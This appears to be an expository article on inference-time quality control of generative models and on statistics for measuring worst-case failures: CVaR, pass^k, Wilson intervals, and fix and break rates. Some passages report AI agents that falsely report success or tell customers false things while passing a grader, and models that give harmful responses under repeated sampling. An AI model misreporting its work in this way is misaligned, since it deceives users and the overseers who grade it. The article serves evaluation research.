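# Inference-time quality control of generative models: average gains, worst-case failures and side effects

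## Sampling-time control, averages and worst outcomes

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, speech or video in response to a request, called the prompt. Training on a large collection of examples sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A sampling-time intervention changes how the trained model draws its outputs without changing the weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups many of these methods under "test-time scaling", meaning extra computation on a query with no lasting change to the model. It distinguishes them from "test-time learning", which updates the model while it is in use.

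Developers usually judge a sampling-time intervention by an average score over many outputs. The average can rise while the worst outputs stay just as bad or get worse, and for many uses the worst outputs are the ones that matter.

### Why one prompt gives good and bad outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampler draws one token by those odds, appends it, and goes round again until it draws an end marker. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

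$$p(x) = p(t_1)\; p(t_2 \mid t_1)\; p(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \cdots p(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Here $x$ is the whole text, $t_1$ to $t_n$ are its tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". Each token drawn depends on all the earlier ones, so a bad token early in a proof can spoil the rest.

The temperature setting controls how random each token choice is. At zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token. Above zero, it samples from the model's probabilities, so repeated runs of one prompt differ (*LLMbench*, 2026). Some variation remains even at zero because the underlying computation is not perfectly repeatable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that zero-temperature runs on identical wording still differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases. Zero temperature also does not remove bad outputs, because if the most probable text is bad, the user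 gets it nearly every time.

Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and clean up the whole picture at once over many steps. In the standard form that Zhao and Schwing (2025) describe in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, each step is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the model's estimate of a slightly cleaner picture. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of producing five pictures of tulips from one prompt by drawing starting noise five times. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows that the same prompt can produce good or poor images depending solely on the seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Typical failures are missing or misplaced objects.

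Speech models have the same problem. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation*, studied open models that read most sentences cleanly but unpredictably fall silent, stop early or loop on a syllable. On a standard corpus of read English, their main model failed in one of these ways on 5.8% of single attempts.

### Five ways to intervene

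A sampling-time intervention changes how likely each output is. For one large family of interventions, He and colleagues describe the sampler's target as a distribution proportional to $p(x)e^{r(x)}$ rather than $p(x)$, where $r(x)$ is a reward or a verifier's score. Each extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative odds by $e$, about 2.7, so an output that the model would almost never produce remains very unlikely unless its reward is enormous. However, Zhao and Schwing cite several theoretical studies showing that guidance does not sample from a distribution tilted in this way.

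Every intervention below has a control strength, the adjustable amount of it that the engineer applies.

Guidance pushes each step of a diffusion sampler further towards the prompt than the model alone would go. Usually, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler multiplies the difference by the guidance scale, which sets the strength of control. A higher scale improves fidelity to the prompt but reduces variety among the images. It does not make every image fit the prompt. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, some starting noises produce a picture that fits under weak guidance, while others drift away from the prompt even under strong guidance.

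Best-of-N draws N outputs for a prompt and returns the one that scores highest. N is the control strength. The score comes from a verifier, which is a test or model that accepts, rejects or scores an output. Asaria and colleagues, for instance, transcribe each recording with speech-recognition software and compare the transcript with the intended text. Where no such check exists, a learned score called the proxy reward stands in for the desired quality. *FUSE* (2026) notes that the verifiers in use are typically other language models or reward models, and that they are imperfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a weak verifier has more chances to pick a confidently wrong output as N grows.

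Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. The system samples many solutions and returns the most frequent final answer, so the method suits questions whose answers can be matched exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The control strength is the number of votes. Voting works when the model reaches the right answer by several routes and its wrong answers differ from each other. It fails when many samples share a misconception and agree on the same wrong answer.

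Activation steering adds a vector to a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods and baselines. One of the simple ones takes the average activations over responses that express a wanted concept, subtracts the average over responses that do not, and adds the difference while the model writes. The steering coefficient scales the vector and so sets the strength of the control. Engineers have used steering to promote or suppress particular concepts, styles and safety-related behaviours.

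The remaining approach is to detect a failure and retry. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an unfinished video into a rough preview, usually by about the tenth of 50 denoising steps, and scores how well it matches the prompt. If the predicted final score falls below a threshold, the system tries a correction that is built from a single frame and takes little compute. If that correction does not suit the failure, the system rewrites the prompt and starts again. The threshold sets the control strength, and raising it catches more failures but also interferes with more videos that would have been fine. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematical reasoning, intervening only when the model's activations predict a wrong answer, because intervening on every answer often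 damaged correct ones.

Each of these interventions is meant to improve a score, called the target metric, such as agreement with the prompt or the share of correct answers. Any other score it may change is a non-target metric. In *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026), a study of voice control in synthetic speech, the target is the vocal change the user requested. The selection procedure keeps candidates that make this change while preserving the words and the speaker's identity, then favours those whose other acoustic measurements change least. A procedure that scored only the requested change would not take those measurements into account.

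### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who promise to improve the worst case may have different things in mind.

One kind of worst outcome is the worst response among many draws on a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when the sampler always took the most probable token. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Even very rare failures matter in deployment because models handle so many queries. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

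Worst outcomes can also mean the worst prompts, those on which the model does badly however often it is sampled. Running each prompt with several seeds helps distinguish these from unlucky draws. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) tests image reconstruction on 700 prompts with ten starting noises each, and finds that some prompts usually succeed, some usually fail, and some give results that depend on the noise. A failure is stochastic if another draw would often avoid it, and systematic if it recurs on nearly every draw. Asaria and colleagues found systematic failures with rare words such as "otorhinolaryngologist", where only two of ten prompts gave a faithful recording within three attempts.

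How much redrawing helps depends on whether failures are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few. Suppose 5% of outputs fail. If every prompt has a 5% chance of failure on each draw, two independent draws and a perfect verifier cut the rate to 0.25%. If 5% of prompts always fail, the same procedure leaves the rate at 5%. Testing one output per prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

Measured reliability also depends on how prompts are worded and which prompts are tested. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compared pairs of answers from the model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. Two answers to identical wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two answers to equivalent wordings. Someone who resamples one wording will therefore overestimate how reliable the model is for users who phrase things their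 own way. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) remove the random draws and vary only the prompts. They define the tail by the model, the measure of severity and the distribution of prompts together. Their estimates shift substantially when the prompt distribution changes, so a result for "the worst 5% of prompts" is meaningful only if that distribution is specified.

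"Worst case" can also mean the most severe errors, whatever prompt or draw they come from. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools). They point out that a harmless formatting mistake and the deletion of a user's files lower accuracy equally. An intervention could halve the number of errors without preventing any of the catastrophic ones. The researchers weight violations of a task's rules by severity and keep the safety score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in that average.

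### A hundred outputs and one average

If 95 of 100 outputs score 70 and the other 5 score 13, the mean is (95 × 70 + 5 × 13) / 100 = 67.15. Three different interventions could each raise it to exactly 70.

| Intervention | The 95 ordinary outputs | The 5 failing outputs | Mean | Mean of the worst 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 13 | 67.15 | 13 |
| Polish the ordinary outputs | 73 | 13 | 70 | 13 |
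| Repair the failures | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Polish further, damage the failures | 73.5 | 3.5 | 70 | 3.5 |

All three raise the mean by the same 2.85 points, so reporting only the mean would hide the fact that just one of them repairs failures. Ordinary outputs outnumber failures by 19 to 1, so raising each ordinary output by one point moves the mean as much as raising each failure by 19. Raising each ordinary output by three points moves it as much as raising each failure by 57, the full distance from 13 to 70. Tuning an intervention on the mean therefore rewards small improvements to good outputs as much as rescues, and the small improvements are often easier to get.

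Polishing can be useful. An illustrator who makes twenty pictures and keeps one may well prefer 73 to 70 and not mind the failures. But a telephone service that reads out dosage instructions has nobody to discard a bad recording before a caller hears it.

A better average does not show whether the tail has improved too. The tail is the worst outcomes, either a stated share of all outcomes or those below a threshold. It needs its own measure, such as the failure rate or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a stated worst share. The last column of the table gives this measure. It also helps to know which outputs improved and which got worse. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates the cases where a new method replaces a wrong answer with a right one from those where it does the reverse, because the change in accuracy shows only the difference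 between them. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting with the small language model Qwen2.5-7B on 198 graduate-level science questions. With 64 votes per question, average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but the chance of a correct answer fell on 56.6% of the questions.

An operating point is one setting of the control strength together with the results it gives, and an operating curve plots a method's results across its settings. A single point can make a method look better or worse than it is. Buzzard (2025) argues in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* that, because text generators can generally trade variety for quality, a higher quality score at one setting does not make a method better, and a fair comparison has to cover a range of settings. The same reasoning applies to averages and worst outcomes. If the mean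 keeps rising up to some guidance scale but the worst images start to deteriorate well before it, a tester who looks only at the scale with the best mean will miss the deterioration.

A side effect is a change, good or bad, that the intervention causes in a non-target metric. Yang and colleagues test whether steering affects fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, comparing the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts. The table of 100 outputs doesn't record side effects. The five repaired outputs might have reached 70 by becoming near copies of one another, and the score would be the same.

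## Defining a failure and measuring the worst outcomes

Testers who want to measure the worst outcomes have to decide what counts as a bad output, preferably before seeing any results. They usually use a pass/fail rule, a low quantile of the scores, or the average of the scores below that quantile (CVaR). Each measure can miss a change that another would catch.

### Pass/fail rules, quantiles and CVaR

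With a pass/fail rule, the tester picks a threshold $t$ and calls any output that scores below it a failure. The failure rate $f$ is the chance of such an output, and the estimate is the share of failures in the sample:

$$f = P(X < t), \qquad \hat{f} = \frac{\text{number of failures}}{n}$$

Here $X$ is the score of a randomly drawn output and $n$ is the number of outputs in the test. Some failures, such as a synthetic voice stopping halfway through a sentence, can be identified without a numerical score.

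Writing a rule for what counts as a failure is often harder than applying it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. An attempt passes only if the company's database ends up exactly as it should, with nothing missing and no unrelated record altered. This rule catches an agent that updates the wrong record and then reports success. But on 477 of the tasks, the rule doesn't cover the agent's final message, so an agent can process a refund correctly, tell the customer something false about it and still pass.

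A failure rate also does not distinguish a near miss from a disaster. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), another benchmark for agents, ranks models mainly by the share of grading criteria they meet. It gives this partial credit to separate a model that completes most of a task from one that fails outright, but the resulting score is still an average.

A low quantile fixes the share of outputs and reads off the score. The 10% quantile is the lowest score $q$ such that at least a tenth of outputs score $q$ or less. For a general share $\alpha$:

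$$q_\alpha = \min\{q : P(X \le q) \ge \alpha\}$$

The outputs below the quantile can get much worse without moving it.

CVaR averages over the whole worst share, so it does respond to what happens below the quantile. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, compute it from the shortfall, the distance by which an output falls below the quantile (zero if it doesn't):

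$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = q_\alpha - \frac{E[\max(q_\alpha - X,\, 0)]}{\alpha}$$

In their example, 4% of outcomes score 0, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 1. The worst 10% consists of the 4% that score 0 and another 6% that score 0.5, so its average is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.3. In the formula, the quantile is 0.5 and the mean shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, which also gives 0.5 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.3.

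The table starts from that example and adds two changes that an intervention might cause. An output fails if it scores below 1.

| Share scoring 0 / 0.5 / 1 | Mean | Failure rate | 10% quantile | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 8% / 88% | 0.92 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 8% / 4% / 88% | 0.90 | 12% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7% / 0% / 93% | 0.93 | 7% | 1 | 0.3 |

In the second row, four outputs in every hundred have gone from half right to useless. CVaR falls by two thirds, but the mean barely changes and the failure rate and the quantile stay the same. In the third row, the mean, the failure rate and the quantile all improve and CVaR does not change, yet the share of useless outputs has risen from 4% to 7%. CVaR combines how often outputs fail with how badly they fail, and here the two changes cancel out. A tester who is particularly concerned about useless outputs should count them separately,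 using a second, lower threshold.

CVaR can also be redundant. Bourigault and colleagues point out that when imperfect outcomes are rarer than the tail level α, the worst share contains all of them plus some perfect ones, so CVaR moves exactly with the mean. With a top score of 1, it equals 1 − (1 − mean)/α, as in the third row. CVaR adds the least when scores are pass/fail (1 or 0). If the failure rate is below α, CVaR is that rate on a different scale, and if it is above α, CVaR stays at zero until the intervention brings the rate below α. CVaR is most useful when scores are graded and equal drops are equally bad, so that a drop from 0.5 to 0 is as bad as a drop from 1 to 0.5.

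### Where to cut the tail

The choice of 5%, 10% or 50% as the cutoff can change which cases look hard. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two driving planners, programs that plot a car's path for the next few seconds, on 151 difficult road scenes. Both planners should do badly on a scene that is hard in itself, so the researchers counted how many scenes were among the worst for both. They counted once with a score based on human ratings and once with displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and an expert driver's path. The last column below shows the overlap expected between two random sets of the same size.

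| Cut-off | Scenes in each planner's set | In common, rater score | In common, displacement error | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 3% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3% |
| Worst 10% | 16 | 4 (25%) | 9 (56%) | 11% |
| Worst 30% | 46 | 25 (54%) | 27 (59%) | 30% |
| Worst 50% | 76 | 53 (70%) | 46 (61%) | 50% |

The set of hard scenes is more consistent under displacement error at the worst 10% and under the rater score at the worst 50%. Overlap rises down the table partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. The counts at the top are also very small, so the gap between 25% and 56% is five scenes.

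Sun and colleagues object that a worst-50% set is no longer a hard tail. They prefer a pass/fail label for whether the planned path adds a danger that the expert's path did not. By that label, the two planners share 46 hard scenes, which is 73% of one planner's set but only 57.5% of the other's. Roughly half of all the scenes fail by that label, so it is no narrower than the cut they criticise. Their more telling result is that 40% of the paths with the highest rater scores still added a danger. Those paths would not appear in the tail of that score at any reasonable cut-off.

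### Variation between prompts and between draws

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variation between prompts from the variation between draws on the same prompt. Each prompt has its own success probability $\rho$, which is fixed but unknown. A tester who draws $N$ outputs on each of $M$ prompts and averages all the results gets an estimate with this variance:

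$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

The first term, $\tau^2$, is the variance of $\rho$ across prompts. The second is the noise from drawing a limited number of outputs per prompt. Drawing more outputs per prompt shrinks only the second term, while using more prompts shrinks both.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts at each. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the mean, was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. A tester would have to attempt 400 different tasks once each to get a standard error of 0.025.

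For a given budget, testing new prompts usually gives a more precise average over the prompts users might send than repeating the same ones. Telling stochastic failures from systematic ones still takes repeated draws, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs an agent several times on each task and separates the tasks it solves every time from those it solves only sometimes.

Random variation between runs of the same system can be larger than the improvements that researchers report. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 software bugs ten times in each of twelve setups, which combined three models, two sets of surrounding software and two temperatures. The gap between a setup's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. In one pair of runs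 at a temperature of zero, the model's outputs matched for 93 tokens and then differed in wording. One run went on to search a single file and broke the code, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

At the typical level of noise in these experiments, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% chance of a false alarm. They apply only to these 500 bugs. Milletarì and Kundu note that repeated runs can make the score on a fixed benchmark as precise as desired but still leave the score on other tasks uncertain.

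### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures of repeated attempts make the difference between stochastic and systematic failures visible. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a task with success probability $\rho$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \rho^k$$

The benchmark's score is the average of the per-task values. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50% on a single attempt. With three independent attempts per task, the first model scores 87.5% on pass@3 (at least one success) and 12.5% on pass^3 (all three succeed), while the second scores 50% on both.

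In practice the tester does not know $\rho$, and estimates both measures from $c$ successes in $N$ attempts at each task:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The brackets give the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from a group, which is zero if the group is smaller than $k$. The tester has to calculate this for each task and then average the results. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) shows how much this order matters. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, gives a language model 119 Chinese-chess endgames that it can win by force, with three attempts at each against a chess engine. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games. If it had that chance on every endgame, its pass@3 would be 52.7% and its pass^3 1.1%. The actual figures were 38.7% and 5.9%, because its wins were concentrated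 on certain positions.

Li and colleagues ran 18 models on their benchmark, Thinkingbox, with 20 attempts at each task. Four of them show how far the measures can disagree:

| Model | Average success | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 |
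| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 38 |

Kimi-K3 ranks first of the 18 models on pass@20, and Claude Opus 5 ranks first on pass^20. Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have averages within a point of each other, but they fail differently. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts were on tasks that it never solved, compared with about 14% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3's failures are therefore mostly stochastic, and retrying would fix many of them if something could recognise a success. Retrying would help GPT-6 Astra much less. However, pass@20 is irrelevant for an agent that alters customers' bookings unsupervised and has only one attempt. GPT-6 Astra is more predictable in that role because it usually either can do a task or can't.

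Li and colleagues calculate the pass^20 column by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 gets a credit of 0.36. They chose this method because the stricter formula above gives zero to any task with fewer than $k$ successes, and so does not distinguish between weak models. Milletarì and Kundu show that the method overstates pass^k on average. Kimi-K3 solved 68 of the 507 tasks every time, which is 13.4% rather than the 17.60% in the table. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 equals its strict count of 241 tasks, so the gap between the two models is wider under the strict count than in the table.

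Pass^k also falls when attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Li and colleagues count connection and software errors as failed attempts. If such errors affected 1% of attempts, even a perfect model would have a pass^20 of only 82%. Because pass@k rises with $k$ while pass^k falls, comparisons make sense only at the same $k$. Bjarnason and colleagues report both at $k = 5$, and one of their agents averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

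### Intervals for rare failures

The textbook interval for a failure rate is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It breaks down for rare failures. If a test finds none, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval claims certainty that the model never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat{f} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{f}(1-\hat{f})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

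For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. Ten failures in 200 outputs give an estimated failure rate of 5%, with an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues used Wilson intervals to check an automatic grader. Human reviewers confirmed all 60 "acceptable" verdicts they sampled. The interval for the grader's accuracy on such verdicts ran from 94.0% to 100%, so the result is still compatible with an error rate of 6%.

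When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean outputs in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives $f \approx 3/n$, the upper bound with 95% confidence. So 300 clean outputs show that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and 3,000 show that it is probably below 0.1%. A tester would need three million clean outputs to show that it is probably below one in a million.

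The rule also applies to successes. GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 attempts at each of 147 Thinkingbox tasks, but its chance of success on any one of them could still be as high as about 15%. Some failures that look systematic may therefore be stochastic, with a low chance of success on each attempt.

Both methods assume independent outputs, but outputs drawn from the same prompt are not independent, because a hard prompt makes all of them worse. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, the 400 attempts at 20 tasks gave about as much information about the average as 47 independent attempts would, so a Wilson interval with $n = 400$ would be much too narrow.

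The standard remedy is to resample by prompt, a method called the cluster bootstrap. From a test with 100 prompts, the tester picks 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every draw for each one. The tester then recalculates the failure rate, CVaR or pass^k, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *APEX-Accounting* uses 10,000 such resamples, and Li and colleagues resample whole tasks in the same way.

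Resampling cannot produce an event that did not occur in the test. Three of the weaker models on Thinkingbox solved no task 20 times out of 20, so their published intervals for pass^20 run from 0.00% to 0.00%. With 507 tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% for the share of tasks that such a model would solve every time in 20 attempts.

Small test sets make the strictest measures very unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on XiangqiBench is 5.9%, or seven of 119 endgames, with a Wilson interval of 2.9% to 11.6%. Chai and colleagues recalculated their results on random subsets of the endgames. In subsets of ten, Gemini's pass^3 was zero 50.6% of the time, and that of GPT-5.5, the second-best model, was zero 75.5% of the time. With ten endgames, the score can only be a multiple of 10%, so it can never equal the 5.9% measured on the full set. Average success also varied widely,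 from 3.3% to 43.3% across the middle 95% of these subsets, compared with 19.7% to 24.3% for subsets of 100.

### How many outputs a test needs

Suppose an intervention cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. For independent outputs, the number needed with the intervention, and again without it, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)]}{(f_1 - f_2)^2}$$

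where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two failure rates. Here that is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 outputs per arm. The tester would expect about 46 failures in one arm and 23 in the other. Halving a failure rate of 20% takes only about 200 outputs per arm to detect, while halving a rate of 0.2% takes about 23,500.

If the failures are systematic, those 2,300 outputs have to come from 2,300 different prompts, because a second output from the same prompt adds no new information.

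Estimating CVaR takes no fewer samples, because the worst 5% of 200 outputs is only ten outputs. In the earlier example, 95% of outputs score 70 and 5% score 13, so the true CVaR for the worst 5% is 13. A sample of 200 should contain ten failures, but about one sample in five will contain seven or fewer. With seven, the worst ten outputs include three good ones and average 30.1. If a tester drew that sample after switching on an intervention that had no effect, the tail average would still appear to more than double.

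When a task involves several model calls, a tester can sometimes estimate the worst outcomes more accurately with the same number of queries. Complete runs seldom reach the steps where the worst outcomes begin, so most queries go to steps that provide little information about the tail. Bourigault and colleagues use a small pilot to estimate how much each step contributes to the uncertainty in CVaR, then restart the process from the steps that matter most and sample those more heavily. On their simple test problems, this needed a quarter to half as many queries as complete runs for the same accuracy. The method works only if the process can be restarted from a chosen step. A small pilot can also miss a rare disaster and direct the sampling away from it. To guard against this, the researchers also tested a version that bases half of the sampling weight on how often the process visits each step.

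## Counting repaired and newly broken outputs

An intervention that raises accuracy by two percentage points may have repaired 20 outputs in every thousand and broken none, or repaired 120 and broken 100. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run the same prompts with and without the intervention, apply the same pass/fail rule to both runs, and count the changes in each direction.

### Fix rate, break rate and the change in accuracy

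Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of $N$ prompts right. The intervention turns a share $r$ of the failures into successes (the fix rate) and a share $d$ of the successes into failures (the break rate). There are $(1-a)N$ failures, so it fixes $(1-a)rN$ outputs. There are $aN$ successes, so it breaks $adN$. The change in accuracy is the difference divided by $N$:

$$\Delta = (1-a)r - ad$$

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any paired test. If $a = 0.9$, $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.06$, then 100 of 1,000 prompts fail without the intervention, which repairs 50 of them. It also breaks 6% of the 900 successes, which is 54. Accuracy therefore falls from 90% to 89.6%, even though half of the original failures are repaired.

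Breakage matters more as baseline accuracy rises. Rearranging the formula shows that accuracy improves only if $r/d$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$, which is 3 at a baseline of 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. With the same $r$ and $d$ as before, the intervention would raise accuracy by 8 percentage points for a model that starts at 75% and lower it by 3.2 points for one that starts at 95%. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that, at a 95% baseline, even fixing every wrong output cannot offset a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

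The same calculation gives a limit for any published pair of repair and spoilage rates. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that intervenes while a language model is writing medical answers. It fully repaired 12.58% of the erroneous answers and spoiled 1.84% of the safe ones, so it should repair more answers than it spoils wherever fewer than about 87% are initially safe. A version that intervenes for at most 64 tokens kept 93% of the repairs but spoiled 2.53% of the safe answers, which lowers the limit to about 82%.

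The two rates depend on the combination of model, task and intervention. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 67.4%. After reading Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke only 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The models' different baselines explain only part of this contrast, because the break rate also differed, at 27% for Llama 3.2 and 6% for Mistral.

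Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. In *Rethinking Video Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models request a closer look at parts of a video before giving a final answer. On a benchmark of 3,200 questions, Qwen 3.7 Flash fixed 250 answers and broke 250, so its accuracy stayed at 53.16% although almost one answer in six changed between right and wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash fixed 245 and broke 184, a net gain of 61 correct answers.

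Two interventions can also differ in accuracy almost entirely because one breaks more right answers. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL on 340 questions about where objects stand in a picture. A generic instruction to reason, applied to every question, cut accuracy from 87.4% to 76.2% and broke 15.5% of the right answers. Choosing among three correction prompts to suit each question resulted in 87.6% accuracy and broke 2.7%. These percentages imply that the generic instruction fixed 8 of the 43 wrong answers and broke 46 right ones, while the chosen prompts fixed 9 and broke 8.

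Accuracy before and after review does not determine the rates at which wrong answers are fixed and right ones are broken. Reitich discusses a published case in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. It must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers, and it could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones (0% to 100%).

A pooled fix rate can come mostly from one kind of task. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that a recovery method for agents rescued 23.4% of 1,397 failures. The method rescued 27.1% of the 1,187 failures on questions that require searching Wikipedia, but only 2 of 149 failures on spreadsheets. On a task with partial credit, 1,070 of the study's 2,400 runs improved, 1,322 stayed the same and 8 got worse. A tester can count outcomes in these three categories whenever a pass/fail rule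 would discard too much information.

### Why rerunning only the failures misleads

If failures are partly due to chance, almost any repair method will look effective in a test that collects the failures, applies the method and counts how many now succeed.

Suppose 1,000 prompts each fail 10% of the time at random. The first run produces about 100 failures. The prompts that failed are no harder than the rest, so if the tester reruns them without any intervention, about 90 succeed, giving a "repair rate" of 90%. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to be closer to their average next time. If the tester also reruns the 900 successes, about 90 of them fail, so overall accuracy is still about 90%.

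The two flows balance whatever the mix of easy and hard prompts. If a prompt succeeds with probability $\rho$ on each independent draw, the chance of a failure followed by a success is $(1-\rho)\rho$, and the chance of a success followed by a failure is $\rho(1-\rho)$. A plain rerun therefore fixes and breaks the same number of outputs on average, and its expected fix rate is approximately

$$r_0 = \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{1-a}$$

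Its size depends on how many of the failures are stochastic. The table shows the expected results of running the 1,000 prompts a second time in four situations. In each, the first run had 900 successes and 100 failures.

| Second run | Fixed, of 100 | Broken, of 900 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun, all failures stochastic | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Plain rerun, half the failures systematic | 47 | 47 | 90% |
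| Plain rerun, all failures systematic | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Intervention that halves every prompt's 10% failure rate | 95 | 45 | 95% |

The last row describes a very good intervention. Most of its benefit is among the earlier successes, where 45 fail instead of the 90 that fail in a plain rerun. Someone who reran only the failures would see 95 repairs instead of 90, and could easily attribute the difference to noise.

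To correct for this, the tester redraws the failures without the intervention, allowing the same number of attempts, and compares the two fix rates. The tester also reruns the successes with and without the intervention and compares the break rates. In each case, the intervention's effect is the difference from the plain rerun.

The design of some evaluations inflates the repair rate. *CausalFlow* (2026), which proposes a repair method for agents, computes its repair rate only over failed runs and gives direct answering a rate of 0% "by definition". If some of the failures are stochastic, a second direct attempt would score above zero. *CausalFlow* also reports accuracy over the whole task after repair, which is harder to inflate in this way.

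Retrying is still worthwhile where a system can recognise its failures. But the gain comes from generating a new output, and a system without diagnosis or critique would have achieved it with less compute.

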